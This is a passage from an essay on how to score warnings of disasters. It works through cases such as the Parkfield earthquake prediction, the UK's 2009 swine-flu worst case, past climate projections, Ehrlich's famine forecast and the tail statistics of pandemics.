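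Barnes, Gruntfest and colleagues (2007) suggested a less mathematical remedy in *False Alarms and Close Calls*, an article about weather warnings. They objected that counting every warning as a hit or a false alarm gives forecasters no credit for coming close, and added a separate category for close calls. This shows readers how many near misses there were, which an average would hide.

### Deciding which forms are close

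Dates and sizes have a natural order, and places have distances between them, but the closest wrong answer isn't always the best one. Mărginean's example is the year that Romania's national day commemorates, which is 1918. Although 1929 is closer, he thinks 1859 is arguably a better guess, because Wallachia and Moldova united that year and nothing comparable happened in 1929.

The form of an event, such as where a virus came from, has no order until somebody chooses one. In *A Note on Verisimilitude and Accuracy*, McCutcheon proved that for any finite list of outcomes, and any distances chosen between them, there is a strictly proper score that gives credit for nearer misses in a sense close to Schoenfield's. He treats each pair of outcomes as a single outcome, applies the logarithmic score, and adds up the results, giving more weight to pairs that are close together. A forecaster who puts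 most of her probability on outcomes near the true one does well because the most heavily weighted pairs combine those outcomes with the true one.

Suppose a wild virus escapes from a laboratory that had collected it. Fiona had given 60% to a natural outbreak, 20% to a laboratory accident and 20% to an attack with an engineered virus. Grace had given 20% to a natural outbreak, 20% to an accident and 60% to an attack. One judge cares about the virus itself, so he puts the accident one step from a natural outbreak and two steps from an attack. Another cares about whether people were responsible, so she puts it one step from an attack and two steps from a natural outbreak. Both put a natural outbreak three steps from an attack and give each pair of causes a weight of 1 / (1 + distance in steps).

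| Forecaster | Loss, judged by the virus | Loss, judged by responsibility |
|---|---|---|
| Fiona | 1.18 | 1.35 |
| Grace | 1.35 | 1.18 |

Both judges use a proper score, and neither made an arithmetic mistake. Dunn would weight questions according to the interests of the forecaster or the judge, so both rankings could stand. As with a checklist, though, the judge should set the distances before reading the forecasts.

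## Right danger, wrong date

It is easy to tell which of two wrong dates is closer, but people disagree about how much credit a warner should lose for being years off, and whether she should get any. Seismologists have argued about both questions because of a forecast for Parkfield, a tiny town in central California.

Parkfield lies on the San Andreas fault, where two of the Earth's plates slide past each other. Earthquakes of about magnitude 6 struck there in 1857, 1881, 1901, 1922, 1934 and 1966, an average of 21.9 years apart. In *The Parkfield, California, Earthquake Prediction Experiment* (1985), Bakun and Lindh of the US Geological Survey (USGS) forecast the next one for the start of 1988, with a 95% interval of 5.2 years on either side.

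Northwest of Parkfield the fault creeps along without large earthquakes, and to the southeast it stays locked between great ones. The Parkfield stretch sticks for about twenty years while the moving parts around it build up stress, and then it slips. Bakun and Lindh assumed that:

- stress builds up at a constant rate,
- the fault has to slip once the stress reaches a fixed limit, and
- each magnitude 6 earthquake releases the same amount of stress.

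In this model, a smaller shock can trigger an earthquake early, but an earthquake can never come late. Bakun and Lindh used early triggering to explain the 1934 earthquake, which came about a decade ahead of schedule. The 1966 earthquake was back on schedule, 44 years after the one in 1922, or twice the average gap. They left 1934 out of their calculation, which made the remaining dates look very regular and kept the interval narrow.

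They warned in a footnote that the 95% figure meant very little with so few earthquakes. Another method gave 67% by the spring of 1993, and if earthquakes arrived at random at the historical rate, the figure was 31%. The USGS told the public the probability was over 90%.

USGS and the state of California each spent $1 million on instruments to record the predicted earthquake. It didn't come by 1993, but a magnitude 6.0 earthquake struck the same stretch of the fault on 28 September 2004.

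| Part | What seismologists expected | 2004 earthquake |
|---|---|---|
| Place | A stretch of 20 to 25 km at Parkfield | The same stretch |
| Size | About magnitude 6 | Magnitude 6.0 |
| Date | Start of 1988, give or take 5.2 years | September 2004 |
| Direction | Starts in the northwest and spreads southeast | Started in the southeast and spread northwest |
| Warning signs | Possibly a magnitude 5 shock 17 minutes before, as in 1934 and 1966 | None |
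| Mechanism | The fault cannot hold past a fixed limit | The fault held for years longer than the model allowed |

### Was it the same earthquake?

In *Magnitude 6.0*, an official web page about the event, seismologists called it "the anticipated Parkfield earthquake". The California Integrated Seismic Network (CISN) was more careful, conceding in its *Comparison with the forecast* that the date "clearly failed" but adding that the earthquake was "not late according to current models". Those models allow the gaps between earthquakes to vary far more than Bakun and Lindh did, with a standard deviation of 44% of the average gap. The seven known earthquakes came about 25 years apart on average, so the standard deviation is about 11 years, and the 38-year wait after 1966 was only about 1.3 standard deviations longer than average.

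In *The 2004 Parkfield Earthquake, the 1985 Prediction, and Characteristic Earthquakes*, Jackson and Kagan (2006) gave the forecast much less credit. They argued that the 2004 earthquake differed from the predicted one in character as well as date, that the prediction was too vague in several respects, and that an earthquake fitting its general description was reasonably likely by chance. If earthquakes arrived at random at the historical rate, there would be a 59% chance of a magnitude 6 earthquake at Parkfield between the start of 1985 and September 2004. Under the baseline formula, a forecaster who had been certain of one in that period would score only about 0.75 bits.

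The off-on-timing defence, that the forecast was merely early, does not work well here because the model ruled out a late earthquake. Harris and Arrowsmith (2006), in *Introduction to the Special Issue on the 2004 Parkfield Earthquake*, report that long before 2004 the fault had built up as much strain as the 1966 earthquake released. Other researchers blamed a nearby earthquake in 1983 for the delay, but their calculations explain only a few years of it. So the model was wrong about the mechanism as well as the date.

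Before the earthquake, James Savage argued in *The Parkfield prediction fallacy* (1993) that even an earthquake in the near future would fit other, "less-contrived" explanations better, including ones that kept the 1934 earthquake in the data.

Jackson and Kagan's objection is stronger than CISN's defence for the 1985 model. But Bakun and Lindh deserve a little credit for predicting the place and size, and Harris and Arrowsmith note that the 2004 rupture stayed within the expected part of the fault. They don't deserve more because the location was already known from six earlier earthquakes.

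### Deadlines and tolerance windows

The simplest way to score a predicted date is to set a deadline and check whether the event happened before it. This method gives these scores to the forecasters' probabilities of an earthquake by about the start of 1993.

| Forecast | Probability | Brier score | Logarithmic score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bakun and Lindh, main forecast | 95% | 0.90 | 4.32 |
| Bakun and Lindh, other method in the footnote | 67% | 0.45 | 1.60 |
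| Savage | 60% | 0.36 | 1.32 |
| Steven Ward | 32% | 0.10 | 0.56 |
| Random arrival, from the same footnote | 31% | 0.10 | 0.54 |

Savage (1991), in *Criticism of some forecasts of the National Earthquake Prediction Evaluation Council*, gave his figure as 60%, plus or minus 20 points. Ward, a seismologist at the University of California, Santa Cruz, told the Los Angeles Times (1993) that a series of fewer than about ten events tends to look more regular than it is. Much of the period had already passed quietly by the time the two men commented, so they deserve less credit than the table suggests. The other three figures come from the 1985 paper.

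The main forecast's possible loss was also larger than its possible gain. Scored against random arrival, it would have received log₂(0.95/0.31), or 1.6 bits, if the earthquake had come on time. No earthquake came in the forecast period, so it scored log₂(0.05/0.69), or −3.8 bits.

A deadline makes small differences in wording matter too much. Bakun and Lindh wrote that the earthquake should come before 1993, but their interval ran until about March of that year. Savage thought the interval should have ended in October 1991. The forecasters knew in 1985 that the earthquake hadn't happened yet, so he preferred an interval that allowed for error only on the late side. An earthquake in December 1992 would have met Bakun and Lindh's deadline but missed Savage's.

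A tolerance window accepts dates that are close enough to the forecast, but somebody has to decide how close. Bakun and Lindh had already chosen 5.2 years. CISN's judgment that the earthquake was "not late" relies on a much wider tolerance, calculated from seven earthquakes including the late one. Including it is reasonable when forecasting the next earthquake but unfair when grading the last forecast, because a long enough delay will always widen the window.

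### What to believe after the deadline

The LibreTexts textbook chapter *Forecasts Instead of Predictions (The Parkfield Experiment)* compares the experiment to a man waiting for a bus due at noon. When noon passes, he can think either that the bus must be about to arrive or that he has the wrong timetable.

Suppose a judge in 1985 gives equal chances to Bakun and Lindh's main forecast and to random arrival. The chance of no earthquake before 1993 is 5% under the forecast and 69% under random arrival, so if none has come by then, she should give the forecast only a 7% chance of being right. If she still expects an earthquake any day because one is "overdue", she is relying on a theory that the delay has made unlikely.

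A working group handled this well when it reviewed the experiment in USGS's *Earthquake Research at Parkfield, California, for 1993 and Beyond*. It concluded that the 1985 model was too simple and that the forecasters should have allowed for the chance that their assumptions were wrong. It still thought Parkfield was the most likely place in the country to record a moderate earthquake with instruments. Researchers' new estimates of the chance of one there clustered around 10% per year.

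Unlike Miller's followers after October 1844, the working group replaced the failed date with a probability people could check. If the chance of the earthquake was 10% a year, there was a 29% chance that Parkfield would wait at least as long as it did after the start of 1993.

### Scoring the whole forecast

The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) needs no deadline because it uses the probability a forecaster gave to every date. The table gives the losses, in years, of three forecasts, counting only dates from the start of 1985 because earlier ones had already passed without an earthquake.

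| Forecast | CRPS if the earthquake had come at the start of 1988 | CRPS for September 2004 |
|---|---|---|
| Bakun and Lindh's interval, as a normal distribution with a spread of 2.65 years | 0.6 | 14.9 |
| Normal distribution using every gap, including those around 1934, with a spread of 7.2 years | 2.1 | 9.9 |
| Random arrival with an average gap of 21.9 years | 8.3 | 4.7 |

In the first row, the 95% interval is taken to be 1.96 standard deviations on either side of 1988, and dates before 1985 are left out. Including those dates would raise the row's loss for 2004 to 15.2 years.

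Random arrival scored about ten years better on the CRPS than the published forecast, but it would have scored nearly eight years worse if the earthquake had come on schedule. One earthquake therefore can't show that random arrival is the better theory, though it does show how much the narrow interval hurt the published forecast's score. The published forecast would have scored better than random arrival if the earthquake had come at any time up to late 1994, nearly two years after the deadline. So under the CRPS a forecast can still earn credit after a short delay, without anybody having to choose a tolerance.

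The working group's revised forecast of 10% a year from the start of 1993 also scores better than random arrival at the historical rate. For the 2004 earthquake, the revised forecast scores 3.0 years, while random arrival scores 4.5 from the same starting point.

### Scoring an event that hasn't happened

A judge in 1993 did not know when the earthquake would come, so she couldn't calculate the full CRPS. Judges of most catastrophe warnings have the same problem. *Evaluating time-to-event forecasts under fixed-horizon right-censoring* (Taggart, Loveday and Louis, 2026) covers how to score forecasts when the judge knows only that the event had not happened by a fixed date. Taggart, Loveday and Louis work at the Australian Bureau of Meteorology, where forecasters predict when a river will next flood.

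One method is to add up the CRPS only as far as that date. If the event hasn't happened yet, the loss is:

Loss so far = ∫ F(s)² ds, from the date of the forecast to the date of judging

F(s) is again the forecast probability that the event happens by time s. The forecaster's penalty is almost nothing for years when she thought the event was unlikely to have happened yet, and about one year for each year when she was sure it would have.

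| Date of judging | Loss so far, Bakun and Lindh | Loss so far, random arrival |
|---|---|---|
| Start of 1989 | 0.4 | 0.04 |
| Start of 1993 | 3.2 | 0.3 |
| Start of 2000 | 10.1 | 1.4 |
| After the 2004 earthquake | 14.9 | 4.7 |

While a predicted disaster has not arrived, a judge can therefore give the warner a score that gets worse every year, instead of arguing about whether she has failed yet. The score stays proper if the judge decides beforehand when the count will end. Otherwise a critic could choose the result by stopping the count in a quiet year, or a supporter could choose it by waiting until the event came.

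The early cutoff also helps with events that may never happen. Suppose a warner gives a 10% chance that a disaster will never come, and it comes. Her running total stops at 90%, so the full CRPS adds 0.1², or 0.01, for every year after the event, and her loss is infinite. If the judge stops scoring at a fixed date, the loss is finite.

Taggart and colleagues found that, before the event, a judge can fairly score a forecaster's median date, or the date by which the forecaster sees a 10% chance, but not an average date. For example, suppose one warner gives 50% to 2030 and 50% to 2040, while another gives 50% to 2030 and 50% to 2140. Their average dates are 2035 and 2085, but a judge in 2036 would have no evidence favoring either forecast. Warners who want to be scored before the event should avoid giving only an average date.

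### Pace ratios

When a warning describes a series of steps towards a danger, a judge can measure how fast the world is moving through them. A pace ratio divides the time the forecast allowed for some progress by the time it actually took. Eli Lifland and Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, graded their own forecast this way. They first estimated progress at about 65% of the forecast pace, and later at about 75%.

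At 65% of the forecast pace, progress expected to take 12 months takes about 18. If that pace held, a milestone forecast for two years after publication would come after about 37 months, or 32 at 75%. For a milestone forecast for five years after publication, the dates at 65% and 75% are about a year apart.

The ratio separates a forecast that is running somewhat slow from one that is going nowhere, and a deadline can't do that.

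But the pace ratio depends on the starting date. Bakun and Lindh expected a gap of 21.5 years after the 1966 earthquake and the actual gap was 38.3, so their ratio is 56%. Measured from the start of 1985, the expected wait was three years and the actual wait was almost twenty, so the ratio is 15%. Forecasters have a reason to choose an early starting date, because it gives them credit for years that had already passed when they made the forecast.

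Parkfield also shows that a missed date does not always mean the danger built up slowly. Strain on the fault increased roughly on schedule, but the earthquake still did not come. A judge who graded the forecast on strain in 1990 would have found it on pace.

An average hides this problem when one milestone never arrives. Suppose five milestones start together and are each forecast to take 12 months. Four take 16 months, a 75% ratio of forecast to actual time, and the fifth still hasn't happened after 36 months.

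| How the judge treats the fifth milestone | Average pace |
|---|---|
| Leaves it out until it happens | 75% |
| Gives it the highest ratio still possible, 12/36 | 67% |
| Assumes that it will never happen | 60% |

If the first four milestones are test results and the fifth is the disaster itself, the forecast may be wrong about the only event that made it a warning, even though all three averages look respectable. Leaving out unfinished milestones is the worst option because it removes the ones that are going badly. Reporting each milestone separately is better, with the loss so far given for those that have not happened.

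### Warnings that must come true eventually

Anyone who keeps warning of a recurring danger will eventually be right. At the earlier example's rate of four large pandemics a century, the chance of at least one in t years is 1 − e^(−0.04t).

| Period | Chance of at least one pandemic |
|---|---|
| 10 years | 33% |
| 25 years | 63% |
| 50 years | 86% |

A man who announces every ten years that a pandemic is coming within the decade therefore has an 86% chance of being right at least once in fifty years, even if he knows nothing about viruses. If people judge him only on a warning that came true, he will seem able to predict pandemics. To judge him fairly, they have to count all five warnings, of which on average about 1.7 would come true and 3.3 would not.

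Repeating a warning can be reasonable. Someone who says every ten years that there is a 33% chance of a pandemic in the next decade is giving the best available forecast each time. Adding up the stated probabilities distinguishes this person from someone who repeatedly overstates the risk. Five warnings at 33% add up to an expected 1.7 decades with a pandemic, which matches the baseline, while five at 90% add up to 4.5.

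False alarms should also be judged by the probability attached to them. Parkfield had a system of alerts, from D for minor activity up to A, which meant a 37% chance of the expected magnitude 6 earthquake within 72 hours. By the time of the working group's review, the instruments had triggered D about a hundred times and A once, after a magnitude 4.5 earthquake in October 1992. A second A alert followed in November 1993. The expected earthquake didn't come within 72 hours of either A alert. If the 37% was right both times, there was still a 40% chance that both would be false alarms, so the two misses are weak evidence against the alerts.

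Quiet years should count as evidence against a warning even if the danger has never happened and there is no past rate to compare with. Suppose someone is 50% sure that a new kind of disaster strikes at random, on average four times a century, and 50% sure that it can't happen. After fifty quiet years, she should be only about 12% sure that it can. If she repeated the warning with her original confidence, she would be ignoring that evidence.

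### Being early and being late

The CRPS gives a forecast made with certainty the same score whether its date is five years too early or five years too late. People who act on the forecast usually don't consider the two errors equal, because preparing too soon means paying for upkeep, while preparing too late may mean losing everything the warning was meant to protect.

Suppose a town must choose one date to be ready for a disaster. It loses 1 unit for each year it is ready too early and 4 units for each year it is ready too late. Moving the date a year earlier saves 4 units if the disaster would otherwise have come first and wastes 1 if it would not. The move is worthwhile as long as the chance that the disaster comes first is above 1 in 5, so the town should be ready by the date when it thinks there is a 20% chance that the disaster will already have happened.

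If the Parkfield earthquake arrives at random from the start of 1985, that date is near the end of 1989. If both kinds of error are equally bad, it is early in 2000. Both dates come from the same forecast, so neither is more accurate.

A warner who gives the town the 1989 date is giving good advice, even though there is an 80% chance that the date will pass without a disaster. If it does, people will call her an alarmist unless she said at the start that the disaster had only a 20% chance of happening by then. She has no such excuse if she called it the most likely date. Judges should therefore check which kind of date the warner gave before they call her warning early.

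For the scientists at Parkfield, forecasting the earthquake too early did little harm, but forecasting it too late would have been a disaster for the experiment. The working group thought that keeping the instruments running would cost very little compared with what USGS had already invested. Harris and Arrowsmith credit optimism about a predictable earthquake for the number of instruments in place in 2004, and describe the earthquake as the world's best recorded to date. The forecast was badly wrong about the date but very useful to the people who made it. It is unclear whether it needed a figure of 95% to be useful, but the working group recommended continuing the experiment on the basis of a 10% chance a year.

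## Right danger, wrong size

Bakun and Lindh missed the date of the Parkfield earthquake by more than sixteen years but got its magnitude right. Others get the date right but misjudge the number of deaths, sometimes by a factor of a hundred or more. Subtracting one date from the other is a natural way to measure a timing error, but subtraction works badly for death tolls, which range from a handful to billions.

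Suppose a disaster kills 100,000 people after one person predicted 10,000 deaths and another predicted 500,000. The first prediction was closer by difference, since it was off by 90,000 deaths rather than 400,000, but the second was closer by ratio, since it was off by a factor of five rather than ten. Scoring by difference also limits the penalty for understating a danger, because even a prediction of no deaths would be off by only 100,000.

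Ratios suit epidemics because epidemics grow by multiplication. If infections double every three days, one case becomes about 16,000 in six weeks. If they double every three and a half days, it becomes about 4,000. A half-day error in the doubling time therefore changes the total fourfold. Taleb, Bar-Yam and Cirillo (2020) make the general point in *On Single Point Forecasts for Fat-Tailed Variables* that small errors in a growth rate have an "explosive" effect on the total.

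A judge can build ratios into the CRPS by giving some sizes more weight than others, a method that Allen (2023), in *Weighted scoringRules*, describes:

Loss = ∫ (F(z) − 1[z ≥ y])² w(z) dz

This is the earlier formula with death tolls in place of dates and an added weight, w(z). If w(z) = 1/z, a forecaster who was certain of one number loses the natural logarithm of the ratio of the larger to the smaller of that number and the actual toll. A forecast ten times too high then gets the same penalty as one ten times too low. The ratio is undefined if either number is zero, so the judge also has to set a floor, such as one death.

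### Thresholds

Many warnings give a threshold, such as "over a million deaths", instead of a specific estimate. A warner might privately expect 1.1 million deaths, while a judge scores only whether the toll passes a million.

| Actual deaths | Mark | Difference from 1.1 million | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 950,000 | Wrong | 150,000 | 1.2 |
| 50 million | Right | 48.9 million | 45 |

Stating a probability doesn't help much. If a forecaster was 95% sure of more than a million deaths and 950,000 people died, her Brier score would be 0.90, the same as if nobody had died. Rees's bet avoided this problem only because COVID-19 killed far more than a million people.

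A threshold is fair when something changes at that point. If a city has 5,000 intensive care beds, the 5,001st patient is much worse off than the 5,000th, but nothing comparable happens at the millionth death.

### Swine flu in Britain

Britain confirmed its first two cases of H1N1 influenza, or swine flu, on 27 April 2009. On 16 July the government announced a "reasonable worst case" of 65,000 deaths. About 30 people had died by then, according to PharmaTimes' *Swine flu*. The official review, *The 2009 Influenza Pandemic* (Hine, 2010), counted 457 known deaths by March 2010.

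| Figure | Deaths | Ratio to 457 |
|---|---|---|
| Worst case before the pandemic | 750,000 | 1,641 |
| Middle planning range before the pandemic | 210,000–315,000 | 460–689 |
| Worst case of 16 July | 65,000 | 142 |
| Low end of the modelled range | 3,100 | 7 |

The last figure comes from *Forecasting for COVID-19 has failed* (Ioannidis, Cripps and Tanner, 2020), which lists swine flu among the failures of epidemic forecasting.

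The 750,000 figure comes from multiplying two pessimistic assumptions. A planning paper published by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024) assumes that up to 50% of the population would fall ill and up to 2.5% of those people would die. Liam Donaldson, the chief medical officer who had announced the 65,000, later helped estimate the actual fatality rate in 2009. *Mortality from pandemic A/H1N1 2009 influenza* (Donaldson, Rutter, Ellis and colleagues, 2009) put it at 26 deaths per 100,000 cases in England. At that rate, 457 deaths imply about 1.8 million cases, against the 30 million in the plan. The planners' fatality rate was therefore about 96 times too high and their number of cases about 17 times too high, which together made their death toll about 1,640 times too high.

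The recorded death toll may be too low. Straight Statistics' *Flu deaths* argues that swine flu was less mild than many people came to believe. But even if it killed ten times as many people as recorded, 65,000 was still 14 times too high.

### Is a worst case a prediction?

Officials insisted that 65,000 was a planning figure, not a forecast. Hine accepted this distinction but found that people still thought the government was predicting 65,000 deaths. Most people she asked agreed that "reasonable worst case" was an unhelpful phrase because it makes a very unlikely event sound fairly likely. A House of Commons committee reached a similar view in UK Parliament's *Committee publishes report on scientific advice and evidence in emergencies* (2011), and wanted the government to tell people about the "most probable scenarios" too.

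A worst case implies that anything worse is unlikely, though it doesn't predict what will happen. In Parallel Parliament's *Scientific Advice (Emergencies) Debate* (2011), one MP called it a prediction of the worst that might "realistically" happen. The word "realistically" doesn't specify how unlikely the event can be. Ioannidis and colleagues argue that there is no single worst scenario, only a centile, meaning a toll with a stated chance of being exceeded. They ask whether we should prepare for an event with a 0.1% chance or a 0.001% chance, and how much we should sacrifice to do so.

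A judge can score a worst-case forecast properly if it comes with a stated chance. Suppose officials forecast a worst-case toll and say there is a 1% chance of a higher one. The judge deducts 1 point for each factor of ten by which their figure turns out too high, and 99 points for each factor of ten by which it turns out too low. Officials then expect to do best by giving the toll they really believe has a 1% chance of being exceeded.

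| Worst case given | Loss if 457 people die | Loss if 200,000 people die |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 1.0 | 159 |
| 65,000 | 2.2 | 48 |

By this measure, 65,000 was only slightly worse than 5,000 for the pandemic that occurred, and would have been much better for a severe one. But nobody can apply the score without the 1%. Nor can anyone apply it to the imagined death toll in Event 201, a pandemic exercise held in October 2019.

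Judges can also test worst cases as a group. If a government publishes a hundred, each with a 5% chance of being exceeded, about five should be exceeded. The chance that none would be is 0.6%, so a government whose worst cases are never exceeded is probably setting them too high. This can easily happen when planners multiply pessimistic inputs. If two independent inputs each have a 5% chance of being as bad as planners assume, the chance that both are is 0.25%.

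Another defence is that a worst case describes what would happen if nobody acted. A planning document from the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2023) supports this reading, because its worst-case assumptions ignore antiviral drugs, hygiene and modern hospital care. But the response would have to have prevented more than 99% of the deaths to explain the whole gap between 65,000 and 457. By the time vaccination started on 21 October, the country had seen most of the first two waves of infections and fewer than 140 deaths.

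The government also defended the figure as advice. In Parallel Parliament's *Scientific Advice (Emergencies)*, a minister argued that it was better to plan for the worst and be wrong than to find events "much worse than predicted". Tetlock's experts used the same "right mistake" defence. It can justify buying vaccine, but it doesn't make the figure of 65,000 accurate. The defence is also incomplete without the costs, which The Independent's *Swine flu outbreak cost UK £1.2bn* put at more than £1.2 billion.

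The low end of the range deserves more criticism than the worst case. If 3,100 to 65,000 was supposed to cover the likely outcomes, it failed, because the real toll was about a seventh of the lowest figure.

### Correcting the inputs

Some forecasters get it wrong because they have the wrong theory, and others because they put the wrong numbers into a good one. Climate scientists have a way to distinguish the two. Hausfather, Drake and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections*, looked at 17 projections of global temperature published between 1970 and 2001. Each combined a climate model with a guess about future "forcing", the extra energy that greenhouse gases and other influences trap or remove.

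They compared each projection with the actual temperature in two ways. The first compared warming over time, and 10 of the 17 projections matched. The second compared warming divided by the change in forcing, which tests whether the model would have got the temperature right if its author had known the future emissions. On this test, 14 of the 17 matched.

The correction changed five projections from fail to pass and one from pass to fail. The table gives skill scores, where 1 is a perfect match and anything below 0 is worse than predicting no change.

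| Projection | Skill on temperature | Skill after correcting the forcing |
|---|---|---|
| Hansen 1988, high emissions (A) | 0.38 | 0.81 |
| Hansen 1988, middle emissions (B) | 0.48 | 0.79 |
| Hansen 1988, low emissions (C) | 0.66 | 0.28 |
| Mitchell 1970 | 0.91 | 0.41 |
| Average of all projections | 0.69 | 0.69 |

James Hansen, a NASA scientist, called scenario B "perhaps the most plausible". Critics have often pointed out that it overestimated later warming by about 54%. But its forcing also rose 27% faster than the real forcing. Allowing for that leaves an overestimate of roughly 20%, which is within measurement uncertainty.

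Mitchell's projection had the opposite history. Several models from the 1970s ignored the delay in warming caused by the oceans, which made them too sensitive. They also left out every greenhouse gas except carbon dioxide, which made their forcing too low. The two errors cancelled, so the projected temperatures were about right. The correction removes the benefit of this luck. It isn't simply a more generous way of marking, since the average score didn't change.

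Dividing the warming by the change in forcing makes the model look too sensitive in scenario C. Forcing there stops rising in about 2000, so its total change is small, but the temperature keeps rising for a while because the oceans are still catching up. Some matches are also weak evidence. Another 1970 projection counts as a match even though its corrected skill could be anywhere from −0.11 to 0.94.

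The correction is fair to climate modellers because they published their emissions assumptions in advance, and because other people measured the real forcing without using the temperature record. Hausfather and colleagues also argue that climate modellers can't be expected to forecast emissions, which depend on economics, technology and human behavior. And the corrected models could still fail, as three of them did.

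These conditions don't hold for the swine flu forecast. Deaths are the number of cases multiplied by the fatality rate. Correcting the fatality rate turns the planners' 750,000 into 7,800, and correcting the number of cases as well turns it into 457. The same two corrections would also turn a forecast of 10 million deaths, or of ten, into 457. The fatality rate was also one of the main things people wanted to learn from the forecasters.

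Warnings that change behavior are harder to score. Much of the excess forcing in Hansen's forecast came from methane and from halocarbons, the family of gases that includes CFCs, and governments had started to restrict CFCs by the time emissions slowed. A warning shouldn't lose credit because people listened to it. Taleb and colleagues argue that nobody can judge a forecast by its accuracy once people have reacted to it. Ioannidis and colleagues think this is a dangerous excuse, especially when scientists credit lockdowns with the entire gap between predicted and actual COVID-19 deaths. Hansen's case is easier to check because scientists can measure CFCs in the air, while an estimate of the deaths that a lockdown prevented usually relies on a model like the one in question.

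### Ehrlich's famines

In 1968 the Stanford biologist Paul Ehrlich wrote in *The Population Bomb* that hundreds of millions of people would starve to death in the 1970s because the population was outgrowing the food supply. There were famines in that decade, including in Bangladesh, Ethiopia and Cambodia, but most estimates put total deaths in the low millions. Ehrlich's figure was too high by a factor of roughly a hundred, which is similar to the error in the swine flu worst case.

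Doctors could see the swine flu virus spreading and killing people, so only its severity was in doubt. Ehrlich was wrong about the mechanism itself, which was that population growth would leave less food per person and cause more famine deaths. The population grew by several hundred million during the 1970s, much as he expected, but food production grew faster and famine deaths did not rise as he predicted.

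Correcting his inputs doesn't help. His population figures were close, so the main input left to correct is the food supply, which new varieties of wheat and rice increased greatly. But his warning was that food production couldn't keep up, and without that claim he is left with "people starve if there isn't enough food", which nobody disputes. He also couldn't claim that the world had acted in time, because he had written that the famines would come "in spite of any crash programs".

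Chronic hunger has killed far more people than famines have, as a defender could point out, but that was already true before 1968, so predicting it earns almost no credit.

The ozone warning also got the size wrong, but it deserved credit because aircraft measurements showed that chlorine was destroying ozone, as it had predicted. When a warning is wrong by a factor of a hundred, its mechanism may still be right, but a judge should look for direct evidence that the mechanism was operating at all. For Ehrlich's famines, most of the evidence suggests that it wasn't.

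### What a smaller disaster says about extinction

Some people warn that a disaster could kill everyone. If it did, nobody would be left to give them full credit, so the only evidence anyone can have comes from smaller disasters.

How much a smaller disaster shows depends on how quickly large events become rarer than small ones. Pandemics may follow a power law, in which the chance that an event exceeds a given size falls by a constant factor each time the size is multiplied by ten. Among events that kill at least m people:

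P(toll of at least x) = (m / x)^α

The exponent α sets how quickly the probability falls as events get larger. A smaller α means a fatter tail, so very large events are more likely. A pandemic that killed all 8 billion people alive would be 800 times as large as one that killed 10 million.

| Exponent α | Share of events killing at least 10 million that would kill 800 times as many | About one in |
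|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3.5% | 28 |
| 1 | 0.13% | 800 |
| 1.5 | 0.004% | 23,000 |
| 2 | 0.00016% | 640,000 |

An exponent of 0.5 would make extinction an urgent concern after every large pandemic, while an exponent of 2 would make it negligible. Someone who warned of extinction therefore deserves credit for a smaller disaster only to the extent that the disaster is evidence of a low exponent.

A disaster usually gives only slight support to a warning that the tail is fatter than others think. Suppose one person believes that the tail exponent α is 0.5 for pandemics killing at least a million people, and another believes that it is 1, which means a thinner tail. If a pandemic then kills 10 million, the first person's view made a toll of about that size 1.6 times as likely as the second's did, so she gains about 0.7 bits on him. Somebody who had thought the two views equally likely should now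 be 61% sure of hers. If the pandemic had killed only 2 million, she would have lost 0.5 bits. Under these assumptions, any toll below 4 million is evidence against the fatter tail, even though it is a disaster of the kind she warned about.

### Can anyone forecast the size of a pandemic?

Taleb and colleagues think the tail is very fat. They cite Cirillo and Taleb, who analyzed 72 historical epidemics and pandemics and estimated that α is below 1. With an exponent that low, the theoretical average is infinite, and the average of past events never settles down, however many we collect. Even if α were about 1.13, they say, we would need 10¹⁴ observations to estimate the average as reliably as we can with 30 observations of a normally distributed quantity.

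They conclude that forecasting a single death toll is pointless, and that forecasters "would have been wrong anyway, even if they had got their predictions right". They want governments to concentrate on the worst outcomes and stop epidemics early, when it is cheap. On this view, a warner's credit should depend little on whether they named the right death toll.

Ioannidis and colleagues agree that single numbers are a poor summary but say that serious modellers don't rely on them. They mainly object to the 72 events, which they think are the most famous outbreaks and not a fair sample. For example, the list has no epidemic that began in sub-Saharan Africa before HIV in 1920. They also think that thousands of outbreaks may have killed more than 1,000 people, and that historians may not have recorded most of them. In the journal version of the paper, they add that the tail looks less heavy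 once the missing outbreaks are counted.

Outbreaks missing from the records could greatly affect the estimate. Suppose the true exponent is 1, so that for every event killing at least a million people there are 1,000 events killing at least 1,000. If historians recorded every event that killed at least a million but only about 3% of those that killed at least 1,000, the exponent estimated from the records would be 0.5. According to the table, that would make the estimated chance of an extinction-sized event 28 times too high.

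Taleb and colleagues reply that their method is meant to study extremes, and that their list probably includes most pandemics with more than 1,000 deaths. They also repeatedly picked 30 of the 72 events at random and got similar exponents each time. The random sampling doesn't answer the criticism well, because samples from a biased list share its bias. Their first reply is stronger, since missing small outbreaks don't affect an estimate made only from very large ones. The bias would remain only if historians also missed many of the large ones.

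The two sides disagree less about what to do than their tone suggests. Ioannidis and colleagues accept that methods for extreme events may be useful early in an epidemic, when nobody knows how deadly it is, but want to switch to ordinary statistics as data arrive. Taleb's side replies that ordinary data about an epidemic don't make its tail any thinner. This suggests that scoring a warner should take into account what she knew when she spoke. A figure of 65,000 deaths was easier to defend in July 2009, when about 30 people had died, than it would have been in October.

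Neither side's statistics can settle whether a pandemic could cause extinction. Deaths cannot exceed the number of people alive, so the infinite average cannot be literally true, and nobody knows whether the power law stops holding well below that limit. A natural disease that kills its hosts too quickly may run out of people to infect. But Taleb and colleagues note that global travel makes past intervals between pandemics a poor guide to current risk. Historical epidemics also include no engineered pathogens, so their tail is little help in judging a warning of one. A claim that an engineered virus could kill everyone has to rest on biology, and a natural pandemic that kills 10 million people barely strengthens or weakens it.

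## Pandemic warnings judged against COVID-19

Many people warned of a pandemic before COVID-19, but they disagreed about which virus would cause it, where the virus would come from and how many people it would kill. *Module 1 report* (Hallett, 2024), the first report of the UK Covid-19 Inquiry, examines what Britain had prepared for. It puts the worldwide death toll at about 22 million, compared with about 7 million in official counts.

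### What people warned of

Researchers who study existential risk worried most about engineered pathogens. Ord's odds, 1 in 30 for engineered pandemics and 1 in 10,000 for natural ones, imply a 99.7% chance that a pandemic that permanently ruined humanity's future would be engineered. But those odds don't apply to the cause of a pandemic that killed 20 million people. Someone could consistently believe that nearly all pandemics are natural but that nearly all civilization-ending ones would be engineered.

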